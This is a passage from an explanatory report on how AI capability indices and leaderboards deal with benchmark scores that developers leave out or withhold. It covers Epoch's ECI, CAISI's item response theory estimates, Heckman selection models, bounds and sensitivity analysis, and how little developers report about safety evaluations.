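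A model's ECI is the mean of its plausible capability values, and Epoch publishes a 90% interval around it. Epoch now sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models therefore have no intervals, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after normalisation, are between 0.1 and 0.9. For models that qualify, it also keeps the scores outside that range. The rule makes sense because a score of 99% shows that a model's ability is well above a benchmark's difficulty, but not how far above. None of the three invented models would qualify, since even A has only two scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

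### What the index does about withheld scores

The index uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, developers or computing power. A missing score has no effect on the index, whether nobody ran the benchmark on that model or a developer hid the result.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may publish only flattering scores, and that using those alone could bias the index. Epoch reduces this risk by running some benchmarks itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results however they turn out. If Epoch ran Hard on C, the index would include the score of 5 even if C's developer wanted it left out. This is the best protection available to an index that ignores gaps, but it works only for benchmarks that Epoch or another outsider has run.

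The 2025 version also had its own selection effect, because when the data contained several results for a model under different settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. A model tested under more settings therefore had more chances of a lucky score, much as B did when its developer ran Medium five times.

Ho and colleagues looked for signs of benchmark gaming or selective reporting. They estimated each model's capability separately on two sets of benchmarks, nine that at least one of eight large developers had publicly reported and ten that none had. All nineteen were from 2024 or later. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about two and a half months of progress at the rate they had measured. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37, so the result could easily be due to chance.

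That is mildly reassuring at most. Nineteen benchmarks are too few to detect small effects, and a benchmark counted as reported if even one developer had ever published a score on it. Also, if every developer's scores on a benchmark were inflated by a similar amount, IRT would mostly attribute the inflation to an easier benchmark rather than to overrated models.

### How overlap connects the tests

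IRT can compare two models that share no benchmarks, but only if other models or benchmarks connect them. Statisticians call this connection overlap. Data that Epoch AI published with an earlier version of the index include an example from three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath (research-level problems). Meta's LLaMA-13B, from 2023, scored 21% on GSM8K and had no score on the other two. GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, but had no score on GSM8K. GPT-4o mini had scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, so its results help place LLaMA-13B and GPT-5 on the same scale.

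That connection is weak. Five models in the data had scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and all of them scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. These scores show that OTIS Mock AIME is much harder, but they are a poor measure of how much harder. The full index has dozens of other benchmarks, some of intermediate difficulty, so it doesn't rely on these five models alone. But shared models reveal less about relative difficulty when their scores are near 0% or 100%, so counting them can overstate how well two benchmarks are connected.

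In the invented example, only A's results connect Hard to the other tests. If A had scored 40 on Hard instead of 27, Hard's estimated difficulty would have been 1.4 instead of 2, and B's predicted score on Hard would have risen from 12 to 20. A's estimated capability would have stayed at 1, because its score on Hard is used only to estimate Hard's difficulty. A test that only one model has taken therefore provides no information about that model's capability, so A gets no credit for the best published result on Hard.

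Item response theory can't place two groups of models on a common scale if their tests don't overlap at all. Suppose one group took only mathematics tests and the other took only coding tests. An analyst could add 10 to every capability and difficulty in the coding group, and the statistical model would fit just as well, so the scores can't show which group is better. The announcements that Baack and colleagues examined come close to having no overlap, since 63% of the benchmarks in them appeared in only one developer's announcements.

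When Ho and colleagues relaxed the rule that each model needed scores on at least four benchmarks, most capability estimates changed little, but more models came out much higher or lower than expected. They also think the index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. This could affect predictions of scores on those benchmarks.

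Anthropic's version of the index combines Epoch's public scores with internal ones. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a small number of shared evaluations and models connect the internal and external scores, so Anthropic writes that its values are "not directly comparable to public ECI scores" and calls its version the Anthropic ECI, or AECI, to prevent confusion. The two indexes also differ because outsiders can't include Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

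Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview. Few were near its level, so its estimated AECI had a wide margin of error. Anthropic used the index to check whether its models were improving faster than before, and found that recent progress was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as earlier progress, depending on where it divided the two periods. It said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

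Tests of other indices suggest that this choice affects individual models more than broad trends. When Ho and colleagues randomly dropped benchmarks 100 times, the estimated pace of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the trials. *Beyond Benchmarks* removed one family of mathematics tests at a time, and seven of the top ten models stayed in the top ten every time, though one of them moved by as many as six places.

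### How CAISI applies IRT to individual tasks

CAISI runs its own tests, so it has results for individual tasks. It estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by eight months using the simplest form of IRT, in which every task has the same slope. The probability that model i solves task j is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's capability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. CAISI says it chose this form because it is simple and predicts well.

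CAISI weights its five fields equally and gives equal weight to each benchmark within a field. Without these weights, a benchmark with hundreds of tasks would count for far more than one with a few dozen. The weights also largely avoid the problem of split benchmarks, since splitting one mathematics test in two would not increase the total weight of mathematics.

CAISI reports capabilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 has about 3.1 times the odds of solving a given task. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have about a 76% chance.

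In CAISI's table, GPT-5.4 mini has no score on ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test, because of technical problems with the run. Its capability estimate is 749 ± 46, a wider interval than those for V4 (± 28) and Opus 4.6 (± 27), and the missing score may well account for much of the difference. IRT handles this kind of gap well because a technical fault probably has little to do with how well the model would have done.

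CAISI did use IRT to fill in the missing part of V4's cyber score. V4's 32% on the 285 tasks of CTF-Archive-Diamond is an estimate based on the tasks it attempted. In general, this works by estimating each task's difficulty from other models' results, then using the new model's capability to calculate its chance of solving each task it didn't attempt. The estimated score is the average over all the tasks.

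V4's estimated cyber score depends on whether the calculation uses its overall capability or its capability on hacking tasks alone. Overall capability would give a higher score, because V4 did much better in mathematics than in cyber. CAISI did not explain which it used, or how it chose the tasks that V4 attempted. Choosing tasks at random or based on recorded results would not bias the score. CAISI ran the tests itself, so there is no reason to suspect that the developer picked the tasks.

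The later *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had much less data. Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the way it was hosted limited which tests CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute could run. They estimated its overall cyber capability from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. The estimates for other models used more tasks from more areas of cybersecurity, so the interval around Kimi K3's estimate was wider.

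The interval should be wider when there are fewer tasks, but a one-dimensional IRT model's interval doesn't account for the possibility that an AI model is unusually good or bad at one kind of hacking compared with others. All 41 tasks involve attacking V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

UK AISI and CAISI also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, in which an attack takes 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, again well behind the best models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which scored 24%. The agreement between two very different tests supports Kimi K3's place in the ranking better than the width of its interval does.

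### Is one capability enough?

Epoch's index and CAISI's both rate each model's overall capability with a single number. This is reasonable to the extent that models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, and they largely do. Across 17 benchmarks with enough shared models, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

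The wide range of release dates probably raises these correlations. Nearly any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019, so two benchmarks whose scores span many years will correlate. Epoch notes that benchmarks might disagree much more about models released within a year of each other, which are usually the ones people want to compare.

The index's prediction errors also follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares separate indices for each field and finds that, in most generations, Claude models have been better at software engineering than their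 general ECI implies. Their weakness in math may be shrinking, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within a point of their general ECI in that field.

When scores are missing, a model with uneven skills can look better than it is, even if every published score is accurate. Suppose a model is excellent at coding and poor at understanding images, and its developer publishes only coding scores. One-dimensional IRT will estimate a high capability for the model and predict good scores on image tests. That prediction can be wrong even if the developer never ran an image test and so withheld no bad results.

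Multidimensional IRT gives each model several capabilities. With two, the formula becomes

score = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two capabilities, a₁ and a₂ are how much the benchmark depends on each, and d reflects its difficulty. A coding test might have a large a₁ and a small a₂, and an image test the reverse. The model can then be strong on one and weak on the other, but the analyst needs scores that depend on both capabilities to tell them apart. C would need a score on some other test that exposes the weakness Hard exposed.

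Estimating several axes takes a lot of data, as a four-axis extension of Epoch's index shows. Its axes were roughly abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicted left-out scores better than a single-axis version, so the extra axes captured something real. But only 6% of the cells in the table of scores were filled, and at first repeated runs of the same calculation produced different axes. The researchers got consistent axes by assuming that human experts are at least as good as non-experts on every axis and that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some older and smaller models differently on the agent axis.

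No frontier model had a score on any of the eight benchmarks that mainly defined the fourth axis. The assumptions therefore largely determined where recent models stood on it, so the researchers left that axis out of their forecasts. Assuming that new models are better than old ones is reasonable for filling a gap in a research index, but it would be a poor basis for a leaderboard, where readers want to know whether the new model is better.

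IRT also assumes that the remaining errors are independent once capability and difficulty are accounted for. *AI Cartography* (2026) lists this among the unstated assumptions behind leaderboards, and notes that the models on a leaderboard are not independent of one another either. If a model fails 20 tasks for the same reason, those failures provide less evidence than failures on 20 unrelated tasks, and an uncertainty interval calculated as if the tasks were unrelated will be too narrow.

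Jo and Wilson argue that AI models break this assumption more than people do, because their results shift systematically with question wording, settings and context. An index that combines scores from developers and outsiders may therefore count a difference in set-up as a difference in capability. CAISI avoids much of this problem by using the same agent program and budget for every model.

### How many models does IRT need?

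Exam boards can recruit thousands of students, but there are few important AI models. According to *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), even 100 test-takers are typically too few for IRT in human testing. CAISI's trend estimate used 35 models. Its single-slope IRT model needs less data than versions with a separate slope for each task, but each task's difficulty is still estimated from at most 35 results.

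Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied IRT under such conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They took realistic question difficulties and model capabilities from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial results with three common IRT models, and tried to recover the known values with four estimation methods. They ran 18,000 combinations of conditions.

The older methods sometimes could not finish on very large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle them, but their rankings and question-level estimates could be unreliable when there were few models or when capabilities did not follow a bell curve. Both conditions are common in AI, where a table may contain clusters of strong recent models and weak older ones, with little in between.

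These results are more informative than the simulation in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, which compared IRT only with plain averages. Both studies generated their data from IRT models, so the assumptions about scores were correct. The unreliable estimates that Jiang and colleagues found therefore came from the number and spread of models and from the estimation methods. In real scores, uneven skills and related errors add to these problems.

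The findings apply most directly to methods like CAISI's, which work with individual tasks. Epoch's index covers only dozens of benchmarks, so computation is less of a problem, but the newest models in it often have few scores. Epoch's intervals account for some of the resulting uncertainty.

Predictions for real missing scores can still be useful. MathArena withheld models' results on one benchmark at a time and predicted them from the rest. The average error over 258 model-benchmark pairs was 5.53 percentage points. MathArena considers this good enough for approximate comparisons but advises caution when models are close together. This test, like those of BenchPress, used only recorded scores, so it can't show how large the error is for missing scores like C's.

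## Can statistics correct for results withheld because they were bad?

Item response theory and the other prediction methods predict a score of 27 for model C on Hard, because they treat its missing score like any other. C actually scored 5, and its developer withheld the result. Statisticians have methods for scores that are missing not at random (MNAR), but these require information that leaderboards rarely have. The analyst must know either the rule that determines which results are published, or something that affects whether developers report a score without affecting the score itself. Without either, the analyst can still check which rankings stay the same under different assumptions about the missing scores.

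### The Heckman selection model

A selection model describes both the scores and the process that decides which scores people see. The economist James Heckman published the best-known one in 1979. It suits cases like bank loans, where a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and loan officers reject some for unrecorded reasons.

Applied to benchmarks, the model has three parts:

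1. **Reporting.** The developer reports a score if a + u is above zero. Here a sums up the recorded facts that make reporting likely, such as the developer's past habits, and u covers everything else that affects the decision.
2. **The score.** The score equals its predicted value plus an error, ε.
3. **The link between them.** The correlation between u and ε is ρ. If developers tend to withhold disappointing scores, ρ is positive. If ρ is zero, the gaps are missing at random (MAR).

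The model assumes that u and ε follow a joint normal distribution. Reported scores then exceed their predictions by an average of

ρσλ(a), where λ(a) = φ(a)/Φ(a)

Here σ is the standard deviation of ε, Φ(a) is the probability that the developer reports the score, and φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a. The table shows the result for an invented case with ρ = 0.9 and σ = 8 points.

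| Share of scores reported | Reported scores compared with prediction | Missing scores compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +1.4 | −12.6 |
| 50% | +5.7 | −5.7 |
| 10% | +12.6 | −1.4 |

When developers withhold few scores, the published scores are biased upward only slightly, but the withheld scores are very low. If C's developer usually reported 90% of its results, this model would lower C's predicted score on Hard from 27 to 14.4. C's average would then fall from 65.0 to 60.8, which correctly ranks C below A.

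### Why the model needs an instrument

This correction depends on ρ, which the analyst has to estimate without seeing any of the missing scores. The analyst can do this with an instrument, which is a variable that affects whether a score is reported but not the score itself.

Suppose two groups of AI models both have a true average of 27 on Hard. The first group's developers had plenty of room in their announcements and reported 90% of their scores, which averaged 28.4. The second group's developers had little room and reported the best 50% or so, which averaged 32.7. Room in an announcement doesn't make a model better at Hard, so the difference of 4.3 points must come from selection. The formula gives λ = 0.195 for the first group and 0.798 for the second. Dividing 4.3 by the difference between these values, 0.603, gives a ρσ of about 7.1. Subtracting 0.195 × 7.1 from 28.4 then gives 27.0,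 the true average.

If every developer had reported half its scores, the analyst would see only the average of 32.7. The true average could also be 32.7, if developers didn't choose which scores to report based on the results, or it could be lower, if they withheld bad ones.

In real data, reporting rates do vary, but often for reasons that also affect scores. For example, developers may report more results for their stronger models. Software can still estimate ρ in such cases, because λ is a curve and the program can attribute any similar curve in the scores to selection. But the scores might follow that curve for other reasons, so the estimate depends on the assumption of normally distributed errors, which the published scores can't confirm.

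### How much difference an instrument makes

Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested this on artificial data with known true values. In each run, a rule hid about half the cases, and the correlation between the hiding and the outcome's error was as high as 0.9. Howe then measured what share of outcomes fell within intervals meant to contain 90% of them, in regions where the rule hid at least 70% of cases.

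| Method | Coverage with an instrument | Coverage without one |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% | 28.8% |
| Reweighting with the exact selection probabilities | 43.1% | – |
| Heckman, two-step | 88.9% | 40.3% |
| Heckman, joint fit | 89.1% | 84.7% |

Reweighting gives more weight to the kinds of cases that are under-represented in the data. It works when recorded facts explain why results are missing, but here it did worse than no correction. Where most results are hidden, the few visible ones are those with unusually lucky errors, and reweighting makes them count for more. A leaderboard that gave extra weight to rarely reported benchmarks could be skewed in the same way.

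The two-step method first estimates each case's chance of being visible, then includes λ in the model of the outcomes. With an instrument, its coverage nearly reached the 90% target, and its average error in the heavily hidden regions was 0.002. Without an instrument, its coverage fell to 40.3%, which was still better than the 28.8% from making no correction. That is the fair comparison because the data without an instrument were harder for every method.

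Without an instrument, the joint fit, which estimates both equations at once, was inaccurate. Its average error was 0.582, more than the 0.5 standard deviation of the random noise in the outcomes, and it estimated the correlation as 0.14 when the truth was 0.9. Its intervals still contained the right answers 84.7% of the time, but mostly because they were so wide.

These data suited the Heckman model because Howe generated them with normal errors. Howe also tried real data on Californian house prices and wine quality, hiding half the values by a known rule that included an instrument. The two-step method was again the best calibrated in the heavily hidden regions, apart from a version fitted to all the data. But no method reached 90% coverage there, so even a good instrument may not give reliable intervals when the errors aren't normal.

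### Is there an instrument for benchmark results?

Howe also fitted the Heckman model to real benchmark results from Papers with Code, a website that collected scores from machine-learning papers until it closed in 2025. The fits had no instrument, and 8 of the 13 broke down by estimating a correlation of exactly 1 or −1 between the unrecorded influences on reporting and the errors in the scores. Such an estimate is a well-known sign that the data can't determine the correlation.

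The other estimates differed even in direction. For one pair of image-recognition datasets the correlation was 0.87, which suggests that researchers reported their better results. For machine translation it was −0.90, which would mean that they preferred to report their worse ones. Howe presents the exercise as a warning about the method and doesn't claim to have measured selective reporting.

Howe suggests two possible instruments: the page limits of publication venues and the release dates of datasets. A page limit can force authors to drop a table without changing any score in it. But authors choose where to submit, and if better methods go to venues with stricter limits, the limit is related to the scores. Authors can also move results to an appendix. Page limits would be even less useful for announcements by large AI developers, who publish on their own websites and decide how much to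 include.

Release dates affect reporting too, since a developer has little time to run a benchmark that came out a week before it announces a model. Benchmarks released after the announcement can't be used, because they have no reported scores to compare. Dates can also affect scores directly, because newer benchmarks are often harder and older ones have had more time to leak into training data. An analyst might avoid this by comparing benchmarks of similar difficulty released within a few weeks of each other, but there may be too few to estimate anything.

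Leaderboard maintainers who find a convincing instrument can publish corrected averages with intervals, as long as they name and defend the instrument. Without a convincing instrument, a Heckman correction shows only what the averages would be under one set of assumptions.

### Skipped exam questions

Exam boards face a similar problem when students skip questions. Holman and Glas (2005), in *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models*, proposed estimating ability from the gaps as well as the answers. Their method gives each student an ability, θ, and a tendency to answer questions, ξ. Ability predicts whether an answer is right, as in ordinary IRT. The tendency predicts whether there is an answer at all:

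P(student answers question i) = σ(ξ − βᵢ)

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the last section, and βᵢ is higher for questions that students often skip. The method also estimates the correlation between θ and ξ. If students who skip many questions usually do badly on the ones they answer, the method lowers its ability estimates for those students.

This works if students skip questions because of a general habit, but it fails if they skip the particular questions they would get wrong. In *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, Pohl and Becker (2020) simulated both situations with 3,000 students, 32 questions and about 30% of answers missing. The table shows the error in the students' estimated average ability, on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of 1.

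| Why answers are missing | Count gaps as wrong | Ignore gaps | Holman and Glas's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general tendency to skip | −0.925 | 0.039 | 0.001 |
| Students skip only questions they would get wrong | 0.000 | 0.957 | 0.931 |

In the second situation, the method was almost as inaccurate as ignoring the missing answers. It detected that weaker students skipped more questions, but it couldn't account for every missing answer being wrong. Pohl and Becker looked for a way to tell the two situations apart from the data and found none, and the method fitted both sets of data well.

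A more general method, named after Mislevy and Wu, lets the chance of answering depend on the answer itself:

P(student answers question i) = σ(ξ − βᵢ − δᵢXᵢ)

Xᵢ is 1 if the student would get the question right and 0 otherwise. If δ is zero, this is Holman and Glas's method. If δ is a large negative number, students skip only questions they would get wrong.

Robitzsch (2021), in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, applied the general method to mathematics results from about 167,000 students in 45 countries who took PISA 2018, an international test of 15-year-olds. In 44 of the countries, it fitted better than either of the simpler methods it includes. The median δ was −2.61 for questions that needed a written answer, so a student who would have got such a question right had about 14 times the odds of answering it as one who would have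 got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, where a student can always guess, the median was only −0.48.

The choice of method also affected the rankings. Ireland came 15th when missing answers counted as wrong, but as low as 23rd under some of the other ten methods that Robitzsch compared.

Researchers disagree about how much to trust estimates of δ. Robitzsch estimated it from the data and recovered the right average abilities in most simulations. But those simulations used the same formulas as the method, and nobody saw the missing PISA answers, so the PISA estimates depend on the formulas being right. Pohl and Becker say researchers usually don't know how strongly an answer affects whether it is missing, and they recommend using this kind of model to try out different assumptions.

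### Students who choose their questions

Developers who choose their benchmarks are like students who choose which exam questions to answer. In *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice*, Pena, Costa and Oliveira (2018) describe an experiment in which 225 students said which question in each pair they would rather answer, then had to answer both. In one pair, one question was much harder, but 20% of students preferred it, and they did far better on the easier one. The students who chose the easier question did better on both than those who chose the harder one. Similarly, in *Item response models for examinee-selected items*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2012) found in data from a college entrance exam that more able students generally made better choices.

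*An empirical analysis of choice effects in examinee-selected items* (Liu and Wang, 2015) reports a similar experiment with 513 students. Liu and Wang hid the answers to the questions that students had not chosen, then tried to recover the full results. Models that included the students' choices came closer than ordinary IRT. Modelling choice can therefore help, at least when students choose between two questions they have read but not yet answered.

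Some of this could carry over to AI. A developer may tend to publish few results, and an analyst could estimate that tendency from all its releases. *Nonignorable data in IRT models* (Glas, Pimentel and Lamers) extended the skipped-question approach to include background information about the test-taker, which for an AI model could be its developer and release date.

But there are three large differences:

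- **Developers can see their scores before choosing.** This makes them like the simulated students who skipped only questions they would get wrong, for whom Holman and Glas's method failed.
- **Outsiders don't know which tests a developer ran.** An exam board knows which questions were in front of each student.
- **There are few developers and many possible selections.** PISA had about 167,000 students, while Baack and colleagues found 11 large developers with 139 releases in 2025. One of Liu and Wang's methods, from *Non-ignorable missingness item response theory models for choice effects in examinee-selected items*, estimates separate parameters for every possible selection of questions. With 40 benchmarks, a developer has about a trillion possible selections.

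The experimental design from this research would help most. Students had to answer both questions, and the equivalent for AI models is to run the benchmarks that developers left out.

### When the selection rule is known

Selection is much easier to correct for when the analyst knows the selection rule and can see every result it was applied to, as when picking the top model on a leaderboard. That model is probably good, but it was probably also lucky in which tasks the benchmark included, so its score tends to be too high. Economists call this the winner's curse.

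Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the size of this effect by rerunning the contest on random samples of the tasks. Their data for SWE-bench Verified covered 173 systems and 500 tasks. The method has four steps:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats.
2. Rank all the systems on those tasks, and note how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on all 500.
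3. Do this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because luck has less effect on a score from 500 tasks than on one from 268.

The two systems tied for first scored 79.2%, and the method lowered their score to 78.3%. That 0.9-point correction is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025. Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections to the top score ranged from about 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest was on a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

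Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking systems on half of each benchmark's tasks, then scoring the winner on the other half. The winner's score on the first half was too high by an average of 2.38 points, and the correction reduced the error to 0.73 points.

With this method, a leaderboard can report that its leading systems would probably score about 78.3% on similar new tasks. The best system remains unknown because the task results weren't enough to rank the 13 systems, out of 173, in the leading group.

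The method works because Xu and colleagues had task-level results for the losers as well as the winners. When C's developer withholds its score on Hard, there is nothing to resample. Xu and colleagues note that selective reporting can add further bias, which their correction doesn't remove.

### Bounds

Bounds require much weaker assumptions than a selection model. They are the lowest and highest averages possible given the observed scores, and the analyst calculates them by setting every missing score first to its lowest possible value and then to its highest. *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), a blog post on econometrics, credits the economist Charles Manski with first deriving such worst-case bounds in 1990, for treatment effects.

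Hard is scored from 0 to 100, so B's average is between (88 + 50 + 0)/3 = 46.0 and (88 + 50 + 100)/3 = 79.3. C's is between 56.0 and 89.3. Both ranges include A's average of 65.0, so a leaderboard can't rank any of the three models without further assumptions.

These bounds hold regardless of why scores are missing, so people who disagree about a developer's motives can still agree on them. Their drawback is their width, which equals the share of scores missing multiplied by the range of possible scores. If scores are percentages and a model is missing 2 of 40, its bounds are 5 points wide. In the matrix that Zeng and Papailiopoulos assembled, where 77% of cells are empty, the average width would be about 77 points. Rerunning the benchmarks with published scores wouldn't narrow the bounds, because the missing scores would still be unknown.

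An analyst can narrow the bounds by adding assumptions one at a time. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of this approach, describes the aim as finding every value consistent with the data and the assumptions the analyst is willing to keep.

| Assumptions | A | B | C | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores are between 0 and 100 | 65.0 | 46.0–79.3 | 56.0–89.3 | No ranking |
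| Also, no model does better on Hard than on Medium | 65.0 | 46.0–62.7 | 56.0–80.3 | A beats B |
| Also, C's missing score is no higher than its predicted 27 | 65.0 | 46.0–62.7 | 56.0–65.0 | C doesn't beat A |
| Also, B would score its predicted 12 on Hard | 65.0 | 50.0 | 56.0–65.0 | C beats B |

The second assumption is fairly safe if Hard is much harder, and it is enough to put A above B without the third or fourth. The third is plausible if C's developer would have published any score better than expected, but it could be wrong if the developer never ran the test. The fourth relies on the prediction methods from earlier sections.

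### Sensitivity analysis

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst gradually lowers a predicted score until the ranking changes. For C, the analyst starts with the predicted 27 on Hard and subtracts a penalty in case the developer withheld the score because it was low.

| Penalty | C's score on Hard | C's average | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 65.0 | A and C tie, then B |
| 10 | 17 | 61.7 | A, C, B |
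| 22 (the true shortfall) | 5 | 57.7 | A, C, B |
| 27 (the largest possible) | 0 | 56.0 | A, C, B |

Any penalty puts C below A, but C stays above B however large the penalty, provided B's predicted score of 12 is right. Even if C had scored 0 on Hard, B would have needed more than 30 to overtake it. A leaderboard could therefore rank C above B with some confidence without having C's score on Hard. It could also include a note that C ranks below A unless C would have scored at least 27.

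On a larger leaderboard, the penalty per missing score that would erase a model's lead equals the lead multiplied by the number of benchmarks and divided by the number of missing scores. Suppose a model is missing 4 of its 20 scores and, after predictions fill the gaps, leads a rival with complete results by 1 point. A penalty of 5 points per missing score would erase that lead. Earlier, we estimated a penalty of 5 to 7 points for developers who withhold every score below its prediction, so selective reporting might explain the whole lead. Erasing a 3-point lead would take a penalty of 15 points, which is more than the 10 to 13 estimated for developers who withhold only the scores furthest below their predictions.

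The analyst still has to decide which penalties are realistic, and nobody has measured them for AI developers. But if the analyst publishes the penalty at which a ranking changes, readers can judge for themselves whether it is realistic.

### How many hidden attempts can a lead survive?

The same approach works when a developer may have privately tested several versions of a model and submitted the best one. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden versions the developer could have tested before the model's lead stops being statistically significant.

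They applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, comparing models with neighbouring ranks from different providers. In 391 of 394 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be significant, even assuming nobody had tested any hidden versions. Chance alone is therefore enough to put the order of most of these pairs in doubt.

The first-ranked model's lead was one of the three exceptions. It stayed significant with up to 17 hidden versions, assuming that the scores of every pair of versions had a correlation of at least 0.56. The correlation matters because testing near-identical versions gives few extra chances of a lucky high score. When Yang and Chen allowed for uncertainty in their other estimates, the limit fell to 8 versions. With 27 versions, the number Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, the lead would be significant only if the correlation were at least 0.849.

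That correlation is hard to guess. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small model and tested them on the mathematics test GSM8K and the much larger exam MMLU. Across all the individual questions, the versions' results had a typical correlation of 0.90. For the average of the two benchmark scores, it was only 0.46, because GSM8K has fewer questions and so contributes most of the random variation in the average. When Yang and Chen treated whole MMLU subjects, rather than single questions, as the random element, the figure rose to 0.92. The same five models could therefore support a strict or a generous limit on hidden versions, depending on what the analyst treats as random.

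## How should a safety scorecard treat an evaluation that was not reported?

Safety scorecards have fewer published scores to draw on than capability leaderboards do. Mistakes in a scorecard can also matter more, because readers may use it to decide whether a model is safe to release or buy.

### Developers publish little about safety

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, measured how much developers and outsiders publish on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators. They read 186 reports developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, mostly from third parties. They scored the reporting on each subject from 0 to 3, where 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention,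 2 results with little detail on methods, and 3 enough detail to understand the results.

Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this difference probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for third-party papers by subject, so a paper found under bias, for example, would nearly always report something about it, while a developer's release report gets a zero for every subject it leaves out. The developers' low scores are still informative on their own. Only about 15 of the 186 release reports covered the working conditions of labellers and moderators, which outsiders can hardly study without the developer's help.

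Developers' averages ranged from 0.29 for Z.ai to 1.30 for Google, with Anthropic at 0.51 and Meta at 1.18. These scores measure how much a developer reports, so a detailed report of very poor results would score 3.

Reporting has also declined on some subjects. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for eleven models released in the third quarter of 2025. A different mix of developers could explain some of that drop, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within single companies, including Google, Anthropic and Meta. Meta reported bias evaluations in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only mentioned them vaguely for its most recent release.

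The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. Asked about environmental costs, one said that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that the political climate led them to downplay bias, and that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy regulators. Others described practical obstacles. Most of these subjects lack good tests, some organisations lack staff, and some cloud providers won't tell developers exactly where their data centres are, which makes environmental costs hard to calculate. Results that developers withhold to protect their image are probably worse than average, but there is less reason to think so when results are missing for practical reasons.

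The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, compares safety and capability reporting for seven well-known models. It lists which of nine capability benchmarks and nine responsible-AI benchmarks developers reported for each model. The responsible-AI benchmarks include tests of bias, factual accuracy, resistance to misuse and dangerous knowledge.

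| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results but only 5 of the 63 responsible-AI results. Stanford HAI cautions that developers also test safety internally but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare.

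Developers may not be responsible for some of these gaps. The table has no safety results for Grok 4.1, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found results on two of the nine benchmarks in that model's own documentation. The two were Cybench (a set of hacking challenges) and WMDP (a test of knowledge useful for making weapons). The count of five is therefore probably too low. Developers may also have good reasons to drop an old test. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of its Cybench challenges, so the test can no longer show much about the strongest models.

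### Why a result may not be public

A safety result may be missing from the public record for several reasons:

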